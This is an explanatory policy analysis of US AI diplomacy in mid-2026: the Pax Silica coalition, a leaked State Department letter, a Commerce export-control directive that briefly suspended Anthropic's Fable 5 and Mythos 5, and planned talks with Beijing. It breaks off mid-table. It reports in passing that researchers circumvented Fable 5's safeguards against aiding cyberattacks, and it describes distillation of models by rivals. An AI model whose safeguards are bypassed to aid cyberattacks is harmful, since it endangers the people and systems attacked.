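# The US response to China's AI alliance in summer 2026: coalition diplomacy, export controls on frontier models and talks with Beijing

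## What happened between May and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, the United States and China were each recruiting other countries to an artificial intelligence (AI) initiative. The US government had launched Pax Silica, a coalition for securing the minerals, chips, energy and computing that AI needs, in December 2025. China's initiative was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026. Over the same months, US officials cut off foreign access to two of the most capable American AI models, restored it less than three weeks later, and prepared for talks on AI with Beijing. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 partner governments that they could not belong to both groups. These actions raise the question of whether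 Washington was following one policy or several conflicting ones.

Three departments, each under a different official, handled the diplomacy with allies, the restrictions on frontier models and the plan for talks with Beijing. Neither the restrictions nor the plan for talks began as a response to WAICO. A government can pursue all three at once without contradicting itself, so understanding the US response depends largely on who made each decision and when.

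### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The two at issue in June 2026 were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both from the US company Anthropic. They are the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers used the models over the internet and never held copies of them, so Anthropic could switch both off for everyone.

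The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download, and cannot later withdraw access. Chinese open-weight models had been gaining quickly on closed American systems, and President Xi Jinping promoted them when he launched WAICO, according to the Reuters report on the draft letter, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China* (Martina, 2026).

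An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technology can go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. BIS can issue general rules, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a confidential "is-informed letter", as it did with Anthropic.

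### Three departments

The State Department led the coalition diplomacy under Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. Seven countries signed the coalition's founding text, the non-binding Pax Silica Declaration, in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 parties, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Nine of the new parties joined at the second Pax Silica summit on 25 June, according to an announcement by Helberg reported in Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

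That summit also produced the AI Opportunity Statement, a broader and looser text of shared aims with 35 signatories. Some governments signed the Statement but not the Declaration, and the State Department addressed its draft letter to all 35.

The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, and to some extent the White House controlled access to frontier models. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government test new models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter (the June directive) requiring a licence for any foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers describe it as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

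The Treasury led the third track, the AI talks with Beijing. AI is a slightly unusual subject for the Treasury, but it probably took the lead because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already dealing with Chinese officials on trade. The two sides discussed both trade and AI when they met shortly before Xi's visit in September, and Bessent said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*).

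The most direct evidence available on how far the three departments consulted one another is testimony about one decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that the June directive had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler explained that an is-informed letter needs no formal sign-off from any of them (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore legally shut foreign users out of two leading American models without first asking the State Department, in the same month that State was inviting foreign governments to build their AI plans around the United States. Kessler's testimony suggests that the departments made their decisions separately, though it covers only this letter and does not rule out informal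 calls between officials.

### The order of events

| Date (2026) | Event | Track |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to a dialogue on AI | Talks |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the June directive | Model controls |
| 25 June | Second Pax Silica summit opens in Washington | Coalition |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the June directive | Model controls |
| 16 July | 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai | (Chinese initiative) |
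| 21 July | Reuters reports that AI talks are planned for September | Talks |
| 14 August | Reuters reports the draft letter | Coalition |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits the United States | Talks |

The table shows that the US coalition, the restrictions on models and the agreement to hold talks all came before China founded WAICO, so they were not simply a response to it. When WAICO's founders signed, Pax Silica was seven months old, the June directive was no longer in force, and the two presidents had agreed on talks two months earlier.

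The draft letter is the only American move that is plainly a reaction to WAICO, and even that has to be inferred, because the draft is undated and does not mention China by name. But it is addressed to the signatories of a June statement, so it must have been written after that statement, and it warns those governments against membership in competing initiatives. A US official who spoke to Martina anonymously tied the warning to an initiative "designed by China". Kazakhstan's actions had prompted the warning. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June, and three weeks later its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No other country is known to have joined both.

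The June directive had a different origin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials believed somebody had found a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not readily tell foreign users from American ones at that scale, so it disabled both models for all customers. On 26 June the government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) traces these events and judges the government's approach volatile and shaped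 by competing aims, including anxiety over China's access to the best models. China was therefore part of the background, but officials did not mention WAICO, whose founders signed sixteen days after the directive ended, in any of the reasons they gave.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the directive, including cooperation with the government on protocols for future models. He also kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Any government weighing Pax Silica against WAICO in August therefore had to consider a recent US cut-off and the possibility of another.

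The talks are the earliest of the events in the table. On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, as The Washington Times (2026) reported that day. Also on 14 May, Bessent described a new US–China dialogue on AI to CNBC, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson formally confirmed on 19 May that the two heads of state had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis published a week after the summit by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. The two governments may therefore have attached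 different weight to what they had agreed.

In May, the United States and China agreed to hold AI talks, and Bessent said meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have put the first one between mid-June and late July. The date then slipped. On 21 July, five days after the WAICO signing in Shanghai, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit, with Bessent leading for the United States (AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026). Some Chinese commentators, whose argument Asia Times summarises, say the Trump administration sought the September talks because it feared that Beijing was pulling ahead, particularly after China signed up 28 partner countries in Shanghai. But the talks were already planned before the signing. WAICO may have made US officials keener to hold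 them, though none of the reporting shows it.

The dates alone do not rule out a US response to WAICO. Twenty-nine governments need time to agree on a founding text, so officials in Washington may have seen the organization coming and acted ahead of it. This is plausible for the coalition, since Pax Silica set out from the start to reduce its members' dependence on China. It explains very little about the export controls or the talks with Beijing. A directive that shut out Japanese and British users along with Chinese ones would have been a strange way to keep partners from accepting a Chinese offer, and bilateral talks would, if anything, have raised Beijing's standing with the countries it was courting.

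The summer ended with Xi's visit, which did not settle much on AI. The presidents met at the White House on 24 September, the day after their negotiators had extended a trade truce by two months. *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi* (Madhani, Tang and Price, 2026) reported that the two countries were still looking for common ground on AI, among other subjects. Trump called the talks very productive and gave no details. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported that the two governments would keep discussing AI after the visit. On 25 September, however, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, still named creating channels of communication on AI as one of the main challenges. This suggests that no settled channel existed yet, four months after the presidents had agreed to have one.

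### How well documented these events are

The membership of both groups is public, since governments announced their signatures. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for example, confirms that 35 countries and regions took part in the Washington meeting of 25–26 June. *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), from the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, gives the dates of Xi's visit as 23–25 September. Less is public about the American decisions made in between.

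Everything known about the draft letter comes from one news agency's reading of a leaked document and from one unnamed official. The State Department declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send the letter or whether officials would change the wording first. The letter had still not been sent by 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times. The draft is good evidence of what some State Department officials wanted to tell partners in August, but weak evidence of settled US policy. No government is known to have left either body because of it.

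The June directive is better documented, although the Commerce Department did not officially publish it. Anthropic described its contents on the day it arrived, a US official confirmed it, Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and Kessler answered questions about it before Congress. Nobody disputes that it existed or what it required. Less is known about the reasoning behind it. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and Kessler said only that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The conditions for lifting the directive are public only because Reuters saw Lutnick's second letter.

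In May, China's foreign ministry and Bessent both spoke on the record about the talks, but unnamed sources disclosed the September plan. The White House did not immediately release an account of what Trump and Xi said to each other on 24 September.

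## The State Department's case that partners must choose

State Department officials wrote in the draft letter that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is a commitment that a government cannot combine with membership in a competing initiative. The Declaration contains no such condition, so the department's case depends mostly on what such a coalition needs to work, which depends on who belongs to it and what they do together.

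### How Pax Silica grew

The seven founders were all close security partners of the United States, and several, including Japan and South Korea, make advanced chips or the materials and machines that chip factories need. Later signatories were more varied. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed in January 2026, India in February, Sweden in March, Finland and the Philippines in April, and Norway in May. The European Commission signed for the European Union in June. In its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission promised stronger silicon supply chains and new opportunities for European business. Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Portugal and six Latin American countries joined in the same week, and Italy followed at the end of July.

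By then the coalition included countries that mainly contributed minerals, energy, money or, in Panama's case, its canal. These members made the coalition more useful for securing supplies, but they also made it harder to demand exclusive loyalty. Kazakhstan, which borders China and trades heavily with it, joined a Chinese-led AI organization, something a treaty ally such as Japan was never likely to do.

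The membership list reflects no obvious consistent standard of trustworthiness. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean's article for the think tank ORF America, defends the initiative but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Member counts also vary, with Bean giving 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, one party more than ITIF counted in August.

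Observers have also disagreed about what the group is for. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary on India's membership (2026), some saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in semiconductor supply, while the State Department consistently presented it as an AI initiative first. The difference affects the case for exclusivity, because a club can control a chokepoint only by keeping outsiders out, whereas a partnership for building data centres and opening mines usually gains from each new member, regardless of what other groups that member has joined.

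### What governments signed

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the founding text, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the day after the first summit. The short declaration uses noncommittal verbs such as affirm, recognize, believe, encourage and seek. The signatories want to cooperate across the whole AI supply chain, from mineral refining and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models. The closest they come to a promise is that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They also accept that it is important to work together to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", and intend to act "as appropriate" against non-market practices.

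The text does not address membership in other organizations and has no procedure for leaving or for expelling a member. It does not name China either, although its complaints about overcapacity, dumping and excessive dependence are ones Western governments regularly make about China.

The most useful sentence for the State Department is probably the one in which signatories agree that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies" and building ties with reliable partners. A government that has signed this can hardly object when Washington asks how joining a Chinese-led body will make it less dependent on China. But the sentence is about suppliers, and a government can buy a great deal from China or nothing at all, whether or not it joins.

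The AI Opportunity Statement, officially the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is looser still. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the text. The signatories support regulation that encourages investment and innovation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and want to make it easier to invest venture capital across borders. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. The stack is the hardware, networks and software that AI runs on. The news service MLex summarized the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

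The Statement also has no exclusivity clause, and one passage is hard to reconcile with the later demand to choose. Signatories want to advance "trusted AI models", both open-source and closed, and China's main offer to other countries is open-weight models. The word "trusted" may be meant to exclude Chinese models, but the text doesn't define it, so a government could sign the Statement in good faith and go on using them.

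### What members get

Governments that signed the Declaration gain access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to the Reuters report on the draft letter, which the South African site TechCentral carried in full. Governments that signed only the Statement have agreed symbolically on a shared vision with the United States. Access to these opportunities is the main practical difference between the two groups, and its value depends on how much investment arrives.

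By late 2026 there were few concrete results. On 26 March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. The most detailed account of the money, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), comes from Bureaucracy Times, a small news site that could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

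A second project, the "Silicon Highway", would check cargo shipments, starting in Panama. It would verify shipping records cryptographically, use AI to estimate the risk that each cargo poses, and let qualifying cargo through customs faster. The State Department invited bids on 12 August, two days before Reuters reported the draft letter, and gave applicants eight days to respond. It described a commitment of up to $50 million for the Panama pilot and a possible extension to other countries. The programme's public listing showed total funding of $0, which may be a clerical matter. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the contract.

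Larger benefits may come through deals with individual members. The Philippines has agreed to build an industrial hub at New Clark City on land the size of roughly 3,000 football fields. The UAE has an AI Acceleration Partnership with the United States, which Helberg praised when a reporter asked about it at the June summit (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). Such deals can give a government strong reasons to stay close to Washington, but because they are bilateral, the United States could offer or withhold them without Pax Silica.

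Membership can also provoke opposition at home, even before Washington asks a government to turn down anything from China. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the planned hub in November. More than 70 organizations had formed a network to oppose it. They fear that it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Government estimates put its water use at up to 90 million litres a day.

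### The draft letter

Officials urged governments to "choose deliberately" on AI in the draft to the Statement's 35 signatories, writing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They said that signing the Declaration is more than a "membership subscription", and that a government that signs cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters understood this to mean that Washington would exclude countries that also joined China's organization.

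The draft does not name China, but the anonymous US official told Reuters that colleagues had written the letter to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The official found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing vision for AI. The State Department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington said that China opposes politicizing trade and technology, and that such actions would only hold back AI around the world. Kazakhstan's embassy did not reply to Reuters.

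The draft's wording leaves a government some room to argue. It rules out initiatives that are duplicative and whose expectations conflict with those of Pax Silica, so a government could answer that the Chinese body does a different job or that its rules are compatible. The draft also bars a government only from combining such an initiative with its signature on the Declaration. If all 25 Declaration signatories also signed the Statement, about ten of the 35 addressees had not signed the Declaration.

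Bahrain is one of them. Its ambassador signed the Statement in June, although Pax Silica had not admitted the country as a member, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Formally, Bahrain would lose very little by joining WAICO as well, because it has no place in the investment projects and the Statement promises it nothing definite. It could, however, lose the chance of full Pax Silica membership later, and perhaps some goodwill in Washington when it next wants something such as a licence for advanced chips. Losing that goodwill could be serious for a Gulf state with AI ambitions, but the loss would come from US power in general, which predates the letter.

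Warning these governments would still make sense, because they are the ones deciding how far to commit, and a warning is less drastic than an expulsion. If that was the purpose, the department might have done better to write a separate letter to governments that never signed the Declaration, since this one is about the duties of signatories.

Reactions to the leak were mostly sceptical. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* quoted the China analyst Rui Ma, who thought the letter might do the United States more harm than good. Ma said the world was watching one side use supply chains and controlled access as weapons while the other promoted open technology. That contrast is too simple, because Beijing was itself considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. Ma's warning that alliances are not permanent and that incentives change seems harder to answer.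 Several software developers argued that countries should build their own systems and depend on neither side, though The Next Web noted that funding this is harder than proposing it.

The European Union and several European states had joined the coalition by the time the same article appeared, and the State Department had published the list of Statement signatories on 26 June. The article was therefore wrong to suggest that Europe was largely absent and that nobody outside Washington knew who the 35 addressees were. Because the coalition included Europeans, the demand to choose would reach European governments as well as mineral exporters.

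### The argument for exclusivity

No official has published a full argument for making partners choose, but the draft and the anonymous official's remarks contain most of one. A supply coalition depends on trust, because members rely on each other to keep delivering and not to pass on protected technology. A government that has also committed to a rival's project is harder to trust. Governments also have little reason to accept the coalition's costs, such as export controls that lose their own companies sales, if they can enjoy its benefits while belonging to the rival project. On this argument, Washington should reserve the benefits for governments that commit to its side alone.

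The claim about trust is plausible, but how much trust members need depends on what they are doing. A single leak of chipmaking know-how or plans for protecting a power grid can do irreversible harm. A buyer of ore, by contrast, can see whether it arrives, keep a stockpile and look for a second supplier. Kazakhstan prompted the alarm, but the State Department valued it chiefly for its critical minerals, a contribution that requires comparatively little trust.

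The department has a good reply to this. China used its near-monopoly over some critical minerals as a weapon in the tariff war, and Pax Silica exists partly to prevent it from doing so again. A supplier that China could pressure into halting deliveries in a crisis is a weak link, however reliable it is in normal times. Kazakhstan is such a supplier, but it would be one whether or not it belonged to WAICO. China's leverage over Kazakhstan comes from their long border and extensive trade, and leaving WAICO would not remove either.

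Members can also replace some trust with checking. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 proposed a system that would let partners see continuously where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. The system would use cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits, according to Middle East AI News, and G42 offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries. If it worked, the United States could check whether its chips were safe in a country instead of guessing from the country's memberships. This would solve only part of the problem, because no comparable check exists for knowledge that people carry in their heads, or for a government that quietly shares what it heard in a meeting.

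The weakest part of the argument is the idea that joining a rival's project shows a government to be untrustworthy. The official who spoke to Reuters objected to Kazakhstan's signing, but did not accuse it of leaking anything or holding back supplies. The United States has also accepted other memberships of this sort. India belongs to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, and Washington still welcomed it into Pax Silica. An official could answer that BRICS covers many subjects and that China did not design it to compete with the United States on AI. That distinction is fair, but it makes the objection specific to WAICO, and the strength of the objection then depends on what WAICO asks of its members.

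The best defence of the rule is that membership is easy to observe. The State Department can see who has joined WAICO, but it cannot quickly check how 35 governments enforce their export controls or screen Chinese investments. A government that turns down a Chinese invitation also gives something up, and Washington can learn something about its priorities from its willingness to do so. But membership is an unreliable signal. A poorer country may join WAICO only to get cheap models and training for its engineers, and a country that stays out to please Washington may still enforce its export controls badly.

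If members and non-members, or loyal and disloyal members, all get the same treatment, no country has a reason to take on the obligations of membership. This shows that benefits should be conditional, but not that they should depend on staying out of WAICO. They could instead depend on the conduct the Declaration describes, which serves the coalition directly, such as protecting sensitive technology, cooperating on investment security and reducing dependence on a single supplier. The planned cargo system in Panama would work this way, speeding up shipments whose records check out. Such conditions would also deny benefits to a member that stayed out of WAICO but did nothing useful.

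Withholding benefits is also a weak threat when the benefits are small. The department has announced a fund but may not have financed it, and the cargo pilot project has no confirmed contractor. Neither is much compared with whatever China offers. Partners also need to be able to trust Washington, which had cut them off from two frontier models in June.

Carrying out the threat would also work against its purpose. Reuters reported that by making countries choose, the United States hopes to deprive China of resources in the race to build the most advanced AI. If Kazakhstan received the letter and stayed in WAICO, Washington would have to expel a mineral supplier it had celebrated two months earlier, and Kazakhstan would have more reason to sell to China. The threat helps the United States only if it works without being carried out, and a partner with valuable minerals can see this.

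The department's argument from timing is stronger than its argument from trust. WAICO was new, and governments were still deciding what kind of body it was. It had grown from 29 members to 38 by 19 August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pax Silica can tolerate one member that also belongs to WAICO. If ten or fifteen joined both, "trusted partner" would stop meaning much, and by then the department would find it far harder to object. An early warning might prevent that without any expulsions. But WAICO's early growth doesn't show whether such a warning would work, because the State Department had not sent one and the leak was only five days old.

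### Whether a non-binding text can require exclusivity

A non-binding declaration imposes no legal duty, so Kazakhstan broke no obligation to the United States by joining WAICO. The draft called the signature a commitment, and it is a political one, but only to what the declaration contains. Partners could reasonably complain that Washington was adding a condition after they had signed. Kazakhstan and the Latin American members had signed only weeks before.

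The same soft wording also protects the United States. Washington promised only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to technology, and it never promised to trust every signatory forever. It may stop inviting a country to meetings or leave it out of a project for almost any reason. Read this way, the letter announces the terms on which the United States will cooperate from now on, rather than enforcing an old obligation, and governments remain free to refuse them.

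This is the department's best available reply, and it seems legally right, but it has two problems. First, if terms can change two months after a signature, a cautious government will value its place in the coalition less and will want an alternative in reserve, which is the behaviour the letter was meant to stop. Second, seven governments adopted the Declaration together, and nothing in it gives the United States the right to remove a member that Japan or the European Union would prefer to keep. In practice, though, the State Department runs the meetings and could stop sending invitations. It is not publicly known whether the department consulted its partners before drafting the letter.

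The argument for exclusivity therefore supports a narrow rule that keeps governments with close ties to Chinese AI programmes out of work where a leak would do lasting damage. It is much harder to justify excluding them from mining, energy and shipping projects, where the coalition needs their resources and can check what they do.

### What happened to the letter

*Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) described the letter as unsent on 17 August, and it was still unsent in early November. A month later there was no public sign that officials had sent, rewritten or dropped it. The department may have delivered the message privately, which would be normal in diplomacy and leave little trace.

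Meanwhile, Pax Silica moved towards closer cooperation within a smaller group. On 15 November Helberg convened a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco, where the seven original members plus India, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Maxwell, relying on a Bloomberg report, wrote that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign within days.

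The signatories agreed to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks, and sensitive technology, including the materials, software and manufacturing knowledge that could give a hostile country a military or intelligence advantage. They plan five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. They also promised to coordinate against economic coercion. One central aim is to stop sensitive knowledge from leaking, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026).

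This declaration does not name China either, and published accounts of it mention no rule about joining rival organizations. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, spoke of "Collaborative Sovereignty", the idea that countries protect their technological independence through close alliances rather than by working alone. This answered those who want to depend on neither bloc, but it did not forbid anyone from belonging to both.

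Kazakhstan was not among the ten, but neither were most of the countries that had joined since March, including the Philippines and Norway, so its absence does not suggest a punishment. Still, the arrangement gives the State Department much of what it could reasonably want from exclusivity, because sensitive work can go ahead among governments that Washington already trusts while mineral suppliers stay in the wider coalition. No one has said publicly that the department chose this route instead of the letter, and the two could coexist.

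The department may have to explain its terms to Congress. In a statement accompanying its 2027 spending proposals, the Senate Appropriations Committee has called for a State Department strategy covering Pax Silica and foreign AI supply chains. Bureaucracy Times reported the request but had not verified that it had become a legal requirement.

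## The case for controlling foreign access to frontier models

A partner can build its AI plans around American models only if it expects to keep using them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off access to two of the best in a single evening. Officials defended the decision as protection against cyberattacks. The danger they described was serious, but the export control lasted only 18 days, rested on untested law and ended before China founded WAICO. After that, the government relied on requests, voluntary reviews and the possibility of another export-control letter.

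### The June directive, step by step

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work under its Project Glasswing programme. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, they reversed themselves within three days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The Treasury, which was also preparing the talks with Beijing, may therefore have known of the problem before Commerce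 acted. In testimony reported by S&P Global, Kessler, the head of BIS, would not tell Congress whether Jassy had raised it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call."

Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. From then on the company needed a licence to export either model, to pass it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a country. The requirement covered every "foreign person", which the export rules define as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as any organisation incorporated abroad. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

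The order formally required a licence rather than banning foreign access, but Anthropic could not seek a licence for each foreign user of a model offered to hundreds of millions of people. It shut both models down worldwide because it could not screen users by nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic then changed its privacy policy so it could collect citizenship data, presumably to comply with any similar order more narrowly.

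Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Organisations on a list attached to his letter no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's own, as Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) explains. He did not ease the controls on Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first while the one built for the public stayed offline. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, because they could vet a list of companies but not the general public.

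Over the same two weeks, Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new versions and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June.

Anthropic published its commitments under the deal that day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to report serious bypasses quickly. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and agreed to work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. No statute required these commitments, but Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the restrictions, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep them.

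### Two legal grounds and an old definition of "export"

BIS had sent is-informed letters before, often to stop American firms from supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters frequently come ahead of a broader public rule. The June directive was far wider than its predecessors, covering every foreigner in the world.

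Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

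Section 744.22(b) covers the concern that officials expressed, but it does not fit the order they wrote. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer could log in from outside China, and that Anthropic could not tell an officer using a Canadian account from a Canadian. That is a good reason to make Anthropic learn more about its customers, but a weaker reason to treat every Canadian as a risk, particularly as Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses officials had in mind.

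A more basic question is also whether anything left the country. The models' weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, while foreign customers sent requests and received answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June.

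In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power it used in June. The agency's own published opinions also suggest that it lacked this power, although legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

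Commerce has never had to defend its reading in court. Legal commentators have suggested several arguments it might make:

- The controlled item could be the weights. This fits export law best, but ordinary customers never receive weights, so such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including people it needed to fix the problem.
- The controlled item could be the model's answers, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as hacking tools. That might support a ban on certain outputs. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models.
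- Access could amount to handing over the model, because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds a close parallel that counts against the argument. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, although a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

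Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, judged the government's authority plausible on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who wrote after reading the letter were more doubtful. The distillation argument is probably the best of the three arguments for a ban on all foreign access, since it concerns the model as a whole, but it is also the hardest to fit within the existing rules.

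Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act or any other statute allows. The company dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* once Anthropic had restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and no judge ruled on whether remote access is an export.

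Commerce could therefore send another such letter. The next company to receive one will know that Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and HSF Kramer suggests that others consider doing the same. Anthropic has been willing to fight the government in court over other matters. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's separate decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

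### What was in force when China founded WAICO

On 16 July, the day of the WAICO signing, the United States was not enforcing any export control on access to frontier models. A rule on model weights from the last days of the Biden administration still existed, but Trump's Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and was not enforcing it. Lutnick could still reimpose the June restrictions, and there were several looser arrangements.

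| Measure | Dates (2026) | Kind of measure | In force on 16 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June directive | 12–30 June | Export control | No |
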